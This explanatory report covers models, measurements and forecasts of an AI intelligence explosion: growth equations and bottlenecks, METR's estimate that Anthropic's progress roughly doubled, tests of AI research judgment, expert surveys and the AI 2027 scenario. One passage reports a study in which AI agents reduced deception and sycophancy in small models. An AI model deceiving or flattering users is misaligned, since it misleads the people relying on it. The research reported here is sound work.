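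Some better algorithms help only when computing power grows as well. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, while changes that would have helped models of any size contributed a factor of only about 2.6. If that pattern holds, even a large number of AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would soon run out of useful improvements. But as Cunningham and colleagues point out, people may have found algorithms that suit ever-larger computers because they were building ever-larger computers. Researchers with a fixed stock might look for, and find, algorithms that help without more computing power.

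### Tasks that resist automation

AI may do some research tasks long before it can do others. In Thorstad's example, automating nine-tenths of the work makes the research as a whole at most ten times faster.

According to Chan and colleagues, a 2026 working paper by Davidson and three economists found that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause explosive growth despite such bottlenecks. Nobody has good data on which tasks will take longest to automate or how much they would slow the rest.

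Tadepalli, who works at the research organization GovAI, modeled the problem for software alone. AI in his model can improve in two ways. It can become more efficient at tasks it already does, or it can become capable of a larger share of the tasks. If α is the share that AI can do, the most research anyone could get with unlimited AI labor is

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

where L is the number of human researchers and σ now measures how far extra work on one task can make up for too little work on another. With σ at 0 and α at nine-tenths, this is Thorstad's tenfold limit. Tadepalli's preferred value of σ is 0.61, which makes the limit about sixfold if AI can do half of the tasks and more than 350-fold if it can do nine-tenths.

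An explosion requires AI both to get cheaper and to learn new tasks. If AI only gets cheaper, the people doing the remaining tasks limit the pace of progress, while a company whose AI only learns new tasks has to spread the same chips over more of the work. Tadepalli gives each kind of progress its own version of r, and both must exceed 1 for an explosion to occur.

To measure the second kind, he used METR's time horizons. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, he estimated that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. His central estimate of the return on capability is 3.45 (95 percent interval 0.60 to 8.22). For efficiency it is 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). He drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, and 49 percent of the draws led to an explosion, but he warns against reading that figure as a probability.

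In Tadepalli's simulations, efficiency was the tighter limit 80 percent of the time, whereas many skeptics worry most about tasks that AI can't do. That finding depends on the assumption that only task length makes research hard to automate. Choosing a promising research direction may take an expert an afternoon and still be harder for AI than a month of programming. The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need.

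Uneven automation could also produce a short burst of progress. Suppose two processes each use half of a model's computing power, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing power at all, overall efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues call such bursts growth spurts, and expect them mainly where people or machines can check an improvement with little effort.

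They also describe loops that would loosen the limit on chips. Better AI earns more money, which pays for more computing power, which produces better AI. Such loops are slower because somebody has to build factories and data centers, but they don't require software to improve on its own.

### How long each turn of the loop takes

In the growth equation, every tiny improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next, but a real company has to design, train and deploy a new model before that model can contribute. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time, and shows that it determines whether growth can have a vertical asymptote.

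If every turn takes at least a week, only a finite number of turns can fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so A can't become infinite by that date, however much each turn adds. An asymptote requires infinitely many turns in a finite time, so the turns must get shorter fast enough to keep their total length finite. Turns of 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to two years, but the total for turns of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on grows without limit, even though these turns also shrink towards zero. Chalmers's "speed explosion" had an asymptote only because each turn took half as long as the one before.

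Growth in the worked example is much slower if AI improves only once every six months. With p at 1.2, A reaches about 50 after five years instead of 370. After seven and a half years it is about 1,600, whereas in the continuous equation it has already become infinite. Growth is still faster than exponential, but A no longer becomes infinite in a finite time.

Even continuous equations allow growth that is faster than exponential but has no asymptote. If A grows at a rate proportional to A × log A, it eventually outruns every exponential curve but stays finite at every date. Ord suggests this could happen if each AI researcher contributes slightly more as the total number of researchers rises, because they learn from one another. But crowding, or ideas becoming harder to find, could easily outweigh such a small benefit. Once he takes the length of each turn into account, this kind of growth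 becomes the normal case for an explosion.

A round of improvement can take seconds for the software around a model, but it takes months for the main stage of training and decades for replacing the machines that print computer chips. The fastest rounds affect only a small part of what makes AI better, so Ord expects them to stop yielding improvements soon if nothing else changes. Chan and colleagues write that training runs can now take three months or more. Companies could partly avoid the wait by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, though nobody knows how much a model can improve this way.

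Ord guesses that growth would speed up as machines replaced people and shortened each turn, then settle into a very fast exponential once the turns could get no shorter, and finally level off near some limit. He thinks even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring many of the dangers of an explosion.

His results also imply that an explosion would be hard to recognize while it was happening. Monthly growth of 10, then 20, then 30 percent would be faster than exponential, but it would have no asymptote even if the pattern continued. Returns measured over a limited period can't prove or rule out an explosion, because they may change later. Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times.

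### Naam's case for diminishing returns

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam expects very fast progress in AI but doubts that it will run away. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he writes that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

Naam draws on the model of Cunningham and colleagues, who multiply three numbers to find the strength of the loop:

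1. The return to research, r, which they put at 1.
2. The proportional gain in research productivity from one more point on Epoch AI's capability index.
3. The number of index points that a company gains when training efficiency rises about 2.7-fold, which they put at 6.5.

The product has to exceed 1. Since 1 divided by 6.5 is about 0.15, each extra index point must make research more than about 15 percent more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9 percent. They base it on a fourfold speed-up reported by engineers, which they think is probably too high. At 9 percent, the loop has about 60 percent of the strength it needs. Naam's figure implies only 10 to 20 percent.

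He argues more broadly that impressive benchmark results translate into much smaller gains in real research, and that companies keep up the present pace only by spending exponentially more. Ideas get harder to find, so better AI may be necessary just to stop progress from slowing. He also sees no sign of runaway acceleration so far. The speed-up Epoch AI found in 2024 could have been a single change to a faster but steady pace, so it doesn't contradict him.

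One reply is that Naam may be looking at the wrong axes. Whether returns diminish can depend on the units, as with Elo ratings in chess. A chart on which each tenfold increase in spending adds the same number of index points therefore doesn't show that each increase buys less useful work.

This is a good reply to an argument based on the shape of a curve, but it doesn't answer Naam's main claim. If each point on the capability scale represented twice as much progress, each point would add more to research productivity, but a given gain in efficiency would yield fewer points. The two changes cancel, so the strength of the feedback loop stays the same.

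A more serious objection to Naam's claim is that the loop may be getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues say that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and they expect the effect of each index point to keep rising. A low average over the past two years is therefore good evidence that no explosion has begun, but much weaker evidence that none will begin in the next two. In a METR note (2026), two of these researchers call the paper's calibration a very loose first draft and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

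Naam acknowledges he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. The economics writer Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, calls himself agnostic. He expects the AI of 2040 to look "godlike" whether or not an intelligence explosion comes first, though reaching that level by 2040 would still be a slow takeoff.

### More workers or better ones

Doubling A in the growth equation gives a company twice as many researchers of the same quality. Ord treats this as a lower bound, because AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent, and would presumably do some of both. But the equation leaves out the step that matters most for the grades of AI, from matching good researchers to surpassing them.

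If only the total amount of labor mattered, Tadepalli argues, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and in his own model no amount of cheap labor can do a task that is beyond its ability. Within each task, though, he still treats better work and cheaper work as interchangeable. An AI system that chose research directions better than any person would appear in his model only as greater efficiency, so the model leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research judgment.

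Others doubt that large numbers of equally capable AI workers would achieve much, even at today's level of capability. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that agents working in parallel will bring dramatic gains in capability. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts more loss and repetition as a company uses more agents and computing power on a problem, making progress closer to linear than exponential. In the growth equation, both views would mean that λ falls as the workforce grows, whereas the standard model keeps it constant. With λ at 0.6, a million times as many researchers would make research about 4,000 times faster, but nobody has observed a research field grow by anything like that factor.

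A model needs a further assumption to get from an explosion in efficiency to superintelligence. Whitfill and Wu say explicitly that explosive growth in A would also bring explosive growth in intelligence if intelligence keeps rising without limit as effective training compute (computing power multiplied by efficiency) increases. This assumption is a strong form of claim (a), that the same method extends.

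If each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency is worth 6.5 index points, a tenfold gain is worth about 15. Even the smallest increase that Forethought allows for, six tenfold gains, would then add about 90 points, compared with the rise of 48 from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5.2. If the trend continued that far, a software explosion could take AI well beyond any current system. But the trend is based on existing models, and nobody knows whether it would hold so far beyond them.

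In the growth equation, ideas get harder to find at a steady rate, set by β. If the next grade instead needs a new idea, the barrier would appear as a stretch where β was suddenly very large, and no estimate of r from earlier progress would reveal it in advance. Such a barrier could arise if even the best possible neural network fell far short of what another design could do with the same computing power, which Ord lists among the limits that could end an explosion early.

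An enthusiast can answer that a huge workforce of AI researchers would look for the other design. Computer Go went decades without ideas that a few people eventually found, and a field working a hundred times faster might have found them in months. This hope is reasonable if a good researcher could find the missing idea with enough time, but adding copies won't help if finding it takes an ability that they all lack. The equations give the amount of searching but not the chance that it succeeds.

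Models of the growth of intelligence itself rest on an assumption about how much a machine's intelligence helps it design a better one. A post on the blog of CITP, a technology policy center at Princeton, assumes diminishing returns like those in chess, so that machine intelligence, A, improves at a rate proportional to log A. Intelligence then grows only slightly faster than linearly. Kurzweil preferred a rate of A × log A, which makes intelligence grow faster than any exponential. The two formulas differ only by a factor of A, and no measurement of intelligence is good enough to choose between them.

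An explosion might also improve only some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that help AI find better algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the loop to keep going. AI could therefore become far better than people at optimizing software, and perhaps at mathematics, while progressing slowly in work that is harder to check. Progress in that work would speed up too if AI discovered something that helped with everything, such as a method of learning from much less data.

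## What AI companies show about AI speeding up AI research

Anyone who uses a growth model has to guess how much AI already speeds up AI research. People inside the AI companies can measure it by the share of the research work that AI does, how much faster researchers work with its help, and how much faster the company's models improve.

These figures can differ greatly. Suppose researchers spend half their time writing code, and AI starts doing all of it instantly. AI writes 100 percent of the code, but the researchers work only twice as fast. If they also have to wait for computers to run their experiments, the models improve less than twice as fast. An intelligence explosion is a speed-up of progress, so only the last figure, how much faster the models improve, measures it directly, and that figure is the hardest to obtain.

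### The share of the work

Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. OpenAI says AI assists in practically every part of the company, and Google says it assists in almost all work that involves code or technical design.

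The 26 percent figure matters more than the 80 percent figure because an engineer who has to direct and review every change still limits the pace, even if AI writes all the code. The 26 percent figure also rose very quickly, though the remaining tasks may be the hardest to hand over to AI.

AI has improved at the harder parts of programming too. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude succeeded at 76 percent of Anthropic's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times faster in April 2026. That doesn't make Anthropic's real training 52 times faster, since its engineers have presumably already removed most of the waste from the code they use every day.

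Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some debugging problems from OpenAI's own research that experienced researchers solve in hours or days.

### How much faster researchers work

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself*, warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out the true gain. His simplest formula is

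U = M^β

where U is the researcher speed-up, M is the increase in code, and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If β is one-half, an eightfold increase in code makes researchers √8, or about 2.8, times as productive.

The estimated overall speed-up is similar whether or not extra code can make up for a lack of other work, such as thinking and planning. If it can't, researchers will move time from coding to that other work, so code output could have risen eightfold only if coding itself had become more than 20 times faster. That would free a great deal of time, and the overall speed-up would be about 2.75. If extra code can make up for other work, researchers will spend nearly all their time coding. A much smaller gain in coding speed then explains the same eightfold rise, and the overall speed-up is about 3.1.

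The quality of the code matters more. If AI helps most with the least valuable code, Kwa estimates a speed-up of 2.3 to 2.7 times. If AI also writes nearly twice as many lines for the same result, the range falls to about 1.8 to 2.1. He settled on 2.5 as a reasonable estimate, though some of his colleagues disagree. He assumed that researchers divide their time sensibly, but some may be writing code of little value because it has become easy or fun.

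Asking people how much AI helps them is less reliable. In a METR trial in early 2025, software developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. METR (2026) found that a later trial was missing the tasks on which developers expected AI to help most, so that trial probably underestimated the speedup.

AI also changes which tasks people take on. A researcher who uses AI to build a chart in ten minutes instead of two days has saved two days only if she would have built it without AI. So METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI, rather than how much time it saved them.

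In March 2026 the median answer in Anthropic's staff survey was that AI had increased output fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that with a true fourfold speed-up, Anthropic would be just as happy to lose all its AI help if each employee could instead do four hours of work in every hour, including in meetings. Redwood thought a speed-up that large very unlikely. In May METR (2026) judged the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report to be weak evidence, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse.

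Even an accurate figure for how much AI speeds up researchers would overstate how much it speeds up research, because research also needs computing power. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research: if computing power stays the same, the speed-up of research equals the speed-up of researchers raised to the power of 0.55. By this rule, researchers who work 2.8 times as fast produce research about 1.8 times as fast, and they would have to work about 3.5 times as fast to double the pace of research.

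### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR tried to measure how much progress itself had sped up. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models.

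Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, those with clear criteria for success.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| What METR considered | Pace since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
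|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| All evidence, including what Anthropic redacted | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval in the first row covers only uncertainty about each model's score, not about the choice of models. METR said the figure in the third row may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

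The measured speed-up also depends on the starting date. If Anthropic progressed unusually slowly before October 2025, its later pace looks more impressive than it is. METR's comparison period also begins several months before the first reasoning models, so it includes part of the slow stretch that Epoch AI found after GPT-4. Some of the doubling may therefore be the speed-up that Epoch had already reported. However, the newest unreleased models were still above the old trend, which makes a lasting change more likely than a single jump.

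The result surprised some people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that several forecasters brought their dates forward after reading METR's findings.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up by October 2026, but thought that other factors played a large part in late 2025. By that 80 percent guess, if progress doubled, AI added about 0.8 of a year's progress at the old rate and other causes added about 0.2. If the true multiple is 1.4, AI added only about 0.3. Anthropic employees disagreed about AI's share. One told METR that people used to skip experiments that took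 a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Anthropic's own estimate was slightly lower. In its August Risk Report, it said that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its pace, and that its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements, as Benzinga (2026) reported. METR, which read the private version of the report, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

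### From faster models back to faster researchers

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, asked how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working if progress has doubled. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons as follows:

1. Models improve because of better algorithms and more training compute. Growth in computing power did not speed up, so algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times.
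2. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally and only labor speeds up, the labor speed-up must be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or about four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of it, the labor speed-up may need to be about ten times.

She explains that a tenfold speed-up is as if each researcher had ten days to work in every calendar day. It would be worth more than a team ten times as large, since people in a large team get in one another's way.

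In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure, with an average answer that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra's figure can't confirm the doubling either, because she derived it from the doubling. By the same arithmetic, progress at 1.4 times the old pace would require researchers to work only about three times as fast, before allowing for the ideas already used up. That is close to what Kwa had estimated a few months earlier from the amount of code.

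A doubling of the pace of progress counts against the most pessimistic views of claim (c), that effort keeps up with difficulty, but it is not yet an intelligence explosion, because progress could settle at the new pace. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that progress could not have doubled if a shortage of computing power severely limited the value of extra research labor. He still thinks such a shortage could slow progress later. According to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

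### What outsiders can't check

METR had sole control of its conclusions, but Anthropic could remove anything not already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, which the growth models most need.

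Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. This reason is plausible, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment on the most important question, how much of the speed-up came from AI.

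The writer Eryk Salvaggio was more critical. His *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) noted that METR's findings appeared two weeks before Anthropic's shares were due to begin trading, and described the work as commissioned by the company. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyze data. METR also disclosed that a team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague had checked this person's work.

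Salvaggio mainly objects that the benchmarks have checkable answers, which are just what reinforcement learning trains models to produce. Better scores therefore don't show that models are improving at everything else they would need in order to improve themselves. He also complains that METR did not say which kinds of tests it had used.

METR accepts much of this, since it limited its estimate to well-specified tasks and called the link to broader ability uncertain. Davidson also thinks some of the recent speed-up came from reinforcement learning making progress easier, not from more research effort. That is a reason to doubt the 80 percent more than the doubling. However, Salvaggio grants that a computer can check code, and much AI research consists of writing code and seeing whether a score goes up. Training on checkable tasks could therefore speed up a large part of the work even if it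 did little for the rest.

### Google DeepMind's different result

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the lab attributed this to more computing power and organizational investment.

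AI can therefore write most of a company's code without making its models improve noticeably faster. This doesn't refute METR's finding about Anthropic. About 12 percent of Google's code changes had no human contribution, while Anthropic's AI did 26 percent of research and development work with only high-level supervision. These figures measure different things, but they suggest that Anthropic had handed more of the work to AI. If Anthropic had sped up and other companies had not yet done so, that would also help to explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes everyone's models.

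Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, sounded more enthusiastic in an interview published on November 29, calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reported. He may have been referring to newer models than the October findings covered. His claim and the October findings could also both be true of the same models, if AI contributed a great deal but only kept progress from slowing, as Naam suggests it may. The October findings deserve more weight because they rest on measurements, while he gave no figure for how much AI had helped.

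### Whether research judgment is a separate problem

In April 2026 Anthropic wrote, in a passage quoted by Kwa, that AI's help was "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment." Research judgment means knowing which questions are worth asking, what evidence would answer them and when to give up on an approach. If AI has to acquire this judgment separately from engineering skill, it could take over the coding and the experiments while the speed of research still depends on a few people with good judgment.

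AI can already outperform people at research when someone else has chosen the question. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, in which AI agents at Anthropic worked on ten measurable faults in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten faults, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

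This is good evidence that AI can find better solutions than experts can, at least when a measurement shows which solutions work. With such a measurement, an agent can try many methods and needs only one good one. The study can't show whether the agents would have recognized those ten faults as worth fixing or thought of a way to measure them, because people had already done both. Success with small models also doesn't guarantee success with large ones.

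In *TASTE*, also from August, Baig, Joren and Benton tested more directly how well models choose research. Models had to choose between two safety research proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people.

Sixty percent of the 92 pairs is about 55, compared with an average of 46 from guessing. Guessing would produce 55 or more about one time in 25, and the 60 percent was the best score among several models, so the test gives little evidence that any of them had much of the experts' judgment. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Models had improved considerably at other things by then, so this kind of judgment does not seem to come automatically with general ability.

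But *TASTE* measures agreement with experts, and experts can be wrong. Even people matched the labels only about three-quarters of the time. Chan and colleagues cite other work in which AI predicted more accurately than experts which research ideas would succeed and which next steps were worth taking. A model could disagree with the experts about a proposal and be right, but checking would require carrying out both proposals in each pair.

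Salvaggio describes a study that tested AI agents' judgment throughout a research project. The agents received research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference, and the people who wrote the papers graded the agents' work. The agents could build and run experiments, but they made poor use of feedback and kept going after an approach had clearly failed. The graders may have preferred their own way of answering the question, but that wouldn't explain why the agents continued with failed approaches.

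These results suggest that judgment is at least partly a separate problem, though running many small experiments can partly make up for poor judgment. If one in ten of a good researcher's ideas works, and only one in fifty of an AI system's, the system can find just as many good ideas by testing five times as many. That is practical when a test takes minutes, but not when the only convincing test is a three-month training run, because a company can run very few of those. How much poor judgment slows AI research therefore depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments, which is also an open question in the models of computing bottlenecks.

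At Anthropic, people still make the most important decisions. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life." If METR's estimate is right, AI nearly doubled the pace of progress without good research judgment. Once human decision-making becomes the slowest part of the process, AI may need that judgment to speed progress up much further.

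## How surveys and forecasts date the steps

A forecast of superintelligence combines estimates of the year AI reaches the human level and the gap between that year and superintelligence. Most public argument is about the year, but the gap depends more directly on how a forecaster thinks the grades are related. One forecaster can therefore expect human-level AI earlier than another but superintelligence later. Human-level AI in 2028 with a gap of 20 years puts superintelligence in 2048, while human-level AI in 2040 with a gap of one year puts it in 2041.

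### Surveys that asked about both steps

*Future progress in artificial intelligence* describes a survey at a 2009 conference on AGI, in which 21 participants estimated when AI would reach three levels of ability. They gave even odds that AI would pass a nine-year-old's school exams by 2030, pass the Turing test (hold a conversation that people can't tell from a human's) by 2040, and do Nobel-level research by 2045. Their dates for ordinary human conversation and Nobel-level research were only five years apart.

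Müller and Bostrom asked a larger group in 2012 and 2013. They defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine able to do most human jobs no worse than an ordinary person, and asked when it would exist. They then told people to assume that it did exist, and asked how likely it was that within 2 years, and within 30, a machine would greatly surpass every human in most professions. These are the median answers:

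| Group | Replies | Even odds of human-level AI | Superintelligence within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 10% | 60% |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 5% | 55% |
| 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 5% | 50% |
| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 10% | 75% |

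The AGI researchers and the most cited authors gave dates for human-level AI that were only ten years apart. Hardly anyone expected a fast takeoff from there to superintelligence, but the two groups disagreed sharply about whether it would follow within 30 years. The AGI researchers were nearly sure it would, while the most cited authors thought the chance was about even.

*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) objected that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading experts, while the largest group specialized in building general intelligence. The overall 75 percent figure therefore mostly reflects who replied. The 50 percent figure from the most cited authors is a better guide to mainstream opinion at the time, though only 29 of the 100 surveyed replied.

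Müller and Bostrom also asked which research approaches would contribute most. Cognitive science came first, with 48 percent, and artificial neural networks came fourth, with 40 percent. About a third of respondents chose methods that nobody had yet discovered, so many of them were predicting when a machine would arrive without knowing how anyone would build it.

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers how likely an argument for an intelligence explosion was to be broadly correct. The argument was that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 12 percent of respondents in 2016 thought the argument quite likely to be broadly correct, 17 percent likely, 21 percent about even, 24 percent unlikely and 26 percent quite unlikely. Researchers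 were similarly divided in the later surveys.

The explosion argument is about technology in general, so a researcher could accept it without expecting any single machine to become far more intelligent than a person. It also sets a time limit, and many of those who doubted it may have doubted only the speed. The median researcher in 2016 gave a 20 percent chance that technological progress would increase dramatically within 2 years of human-level AI, and an 80 percent chance within 30 years.

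The largest of these surveys, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), covered 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. It reports a 50% chance that unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. The survey a year earlier had put that date at 2060. For every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116, about 70 years later than the date for tasks, even though the two achievements are nearly the same.

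Other details of the wording also mattered. People asked to name a year for a given probability put even odds of human-level AI 17 years away, while those asked to give a probability for a given year put them 34 years away. If a change of wording can double the estimate, a survey can't measure the gap between two grades to within a decade.

### What AI researchers say about automating their own work

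Interviews are less precise than surveys but show more of people's reasoning. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four used to. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. Field and colleagues found them through published papers, conference workshops and personal recommendations.

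Most of the researchers described the same sequence, in which AI would first help with programming, then carry out parts of research on its own, then run whole research projects. They disagreed about whether the last step needed a conceptual breakthrough. Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path of gradual improvements, while academics more often expected major obstacles that only a breakthrough would overcome. This is a dispute about whether claim (a), that the same method extends, holds for the one ability that an explosion requires.

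The split was only approximate. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, because he thought of it as an enormous search through the choices that affect a model's performance. A PhD student argued that nobody can tell in advance which idea will change the field, so a machine has nothing to learn that skill from. Fifteen of the 25 separated having ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought that ideas were easy to come by and that the hard part was telling good ones from bad.

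Twenty of the 25 called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, although 16 gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Only two clearly rejected the premise that AI could improve itself recursively.

Participants blamed the split partly on culture. Company researchers said they had watched one objection after another turn out to be false, and their leaders encouraged them to discuss these scenarios. An academic who raises them risks looking like a crackpot. But companies answer to investors, who reward large promises, and believers tend to leave universities for companies. Both groups have reasons to be biased, so where a researcher works isn't much evidence about who is right.

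In the year since the interviews, AI has quickly taken over programming and experiments, which is closer to what the company researchers expected. The disagreement about ideas is not yet settled. The interviewees were 25 volunteers, many recruited through acquaintances, so the interviews can't show how common each view is.

More recent surveys cover narrower milestones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026 on when AI would succeed 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030, and the median member of the public said 2037. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, said 2028. They are often the cautious group on AI, but here they expected faster progress than the experts did.

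Results from the same institute's main expert panel are also easy to misread. The institute first reported a 23 percent chance of a "rapid" scenario for AI by 2030, then restored the wording of the question after a critic objected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* now explains that the average expert expected 23 percent of the panel to say in 2030 that the rapid scenario fitted best. An expert who was certain of slow progress, but expected 23 percent of colleagues to wrongly choose the rapid scenario, would have given the same answer.

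### Enthusiasts' dates

Kurzweil gave the best-known pair of dates in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, in a passage quoted in MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*. He expected a machine to pass the Turing test around 2029. After "an era of consolidation", the singularity, in which human intelligence multiplies by billions, would arrive in the mid-2040s. That gap of about 16 years is long for an enthusiast, and it counts as a slow takeoff by the usual definition. But his singularity goes far beyond ordinary definitions of superintelligence, so on his account a machine would meet those definitions well before the 2040s.

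Kurzweil derived his dates from the steady exponential growth of computing. His method includes no sudden speedup when machines reach the human level, though more recent enthusiasts expect one.

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, told the story of an intelligence explosion month by month. In the ending where companies race ahead, AI passes four milestones within a year:

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the story |
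|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The programming in AI research, better than the best programmers | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All the intellectual work of AI research, better than the best researchers | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best researchers | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | Every intellectual task, much better than the best people | December 2027 |

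*AI 2027* gets these intervals by estimating how long each step would take if people did all the research, then dividing by how much AI would speed up the work at that stage. For example, if a step would take people 20 years and AI makes research 80 times faster, the step takes three months. *AI 2027* estimates that the later steps would take human researchers decades, so it grants the skeptics' point that each grade is harder than the last. It gets a short gap by assuming that research speeds up more than the difficulty rises, a strong version of claim (c).

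In a later note, the group explained that 2027, which many readers took as a firm prediction, was the single most likely year, and that their medians were somewhat later. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* treating it as roughly the 80th percentile for speed.

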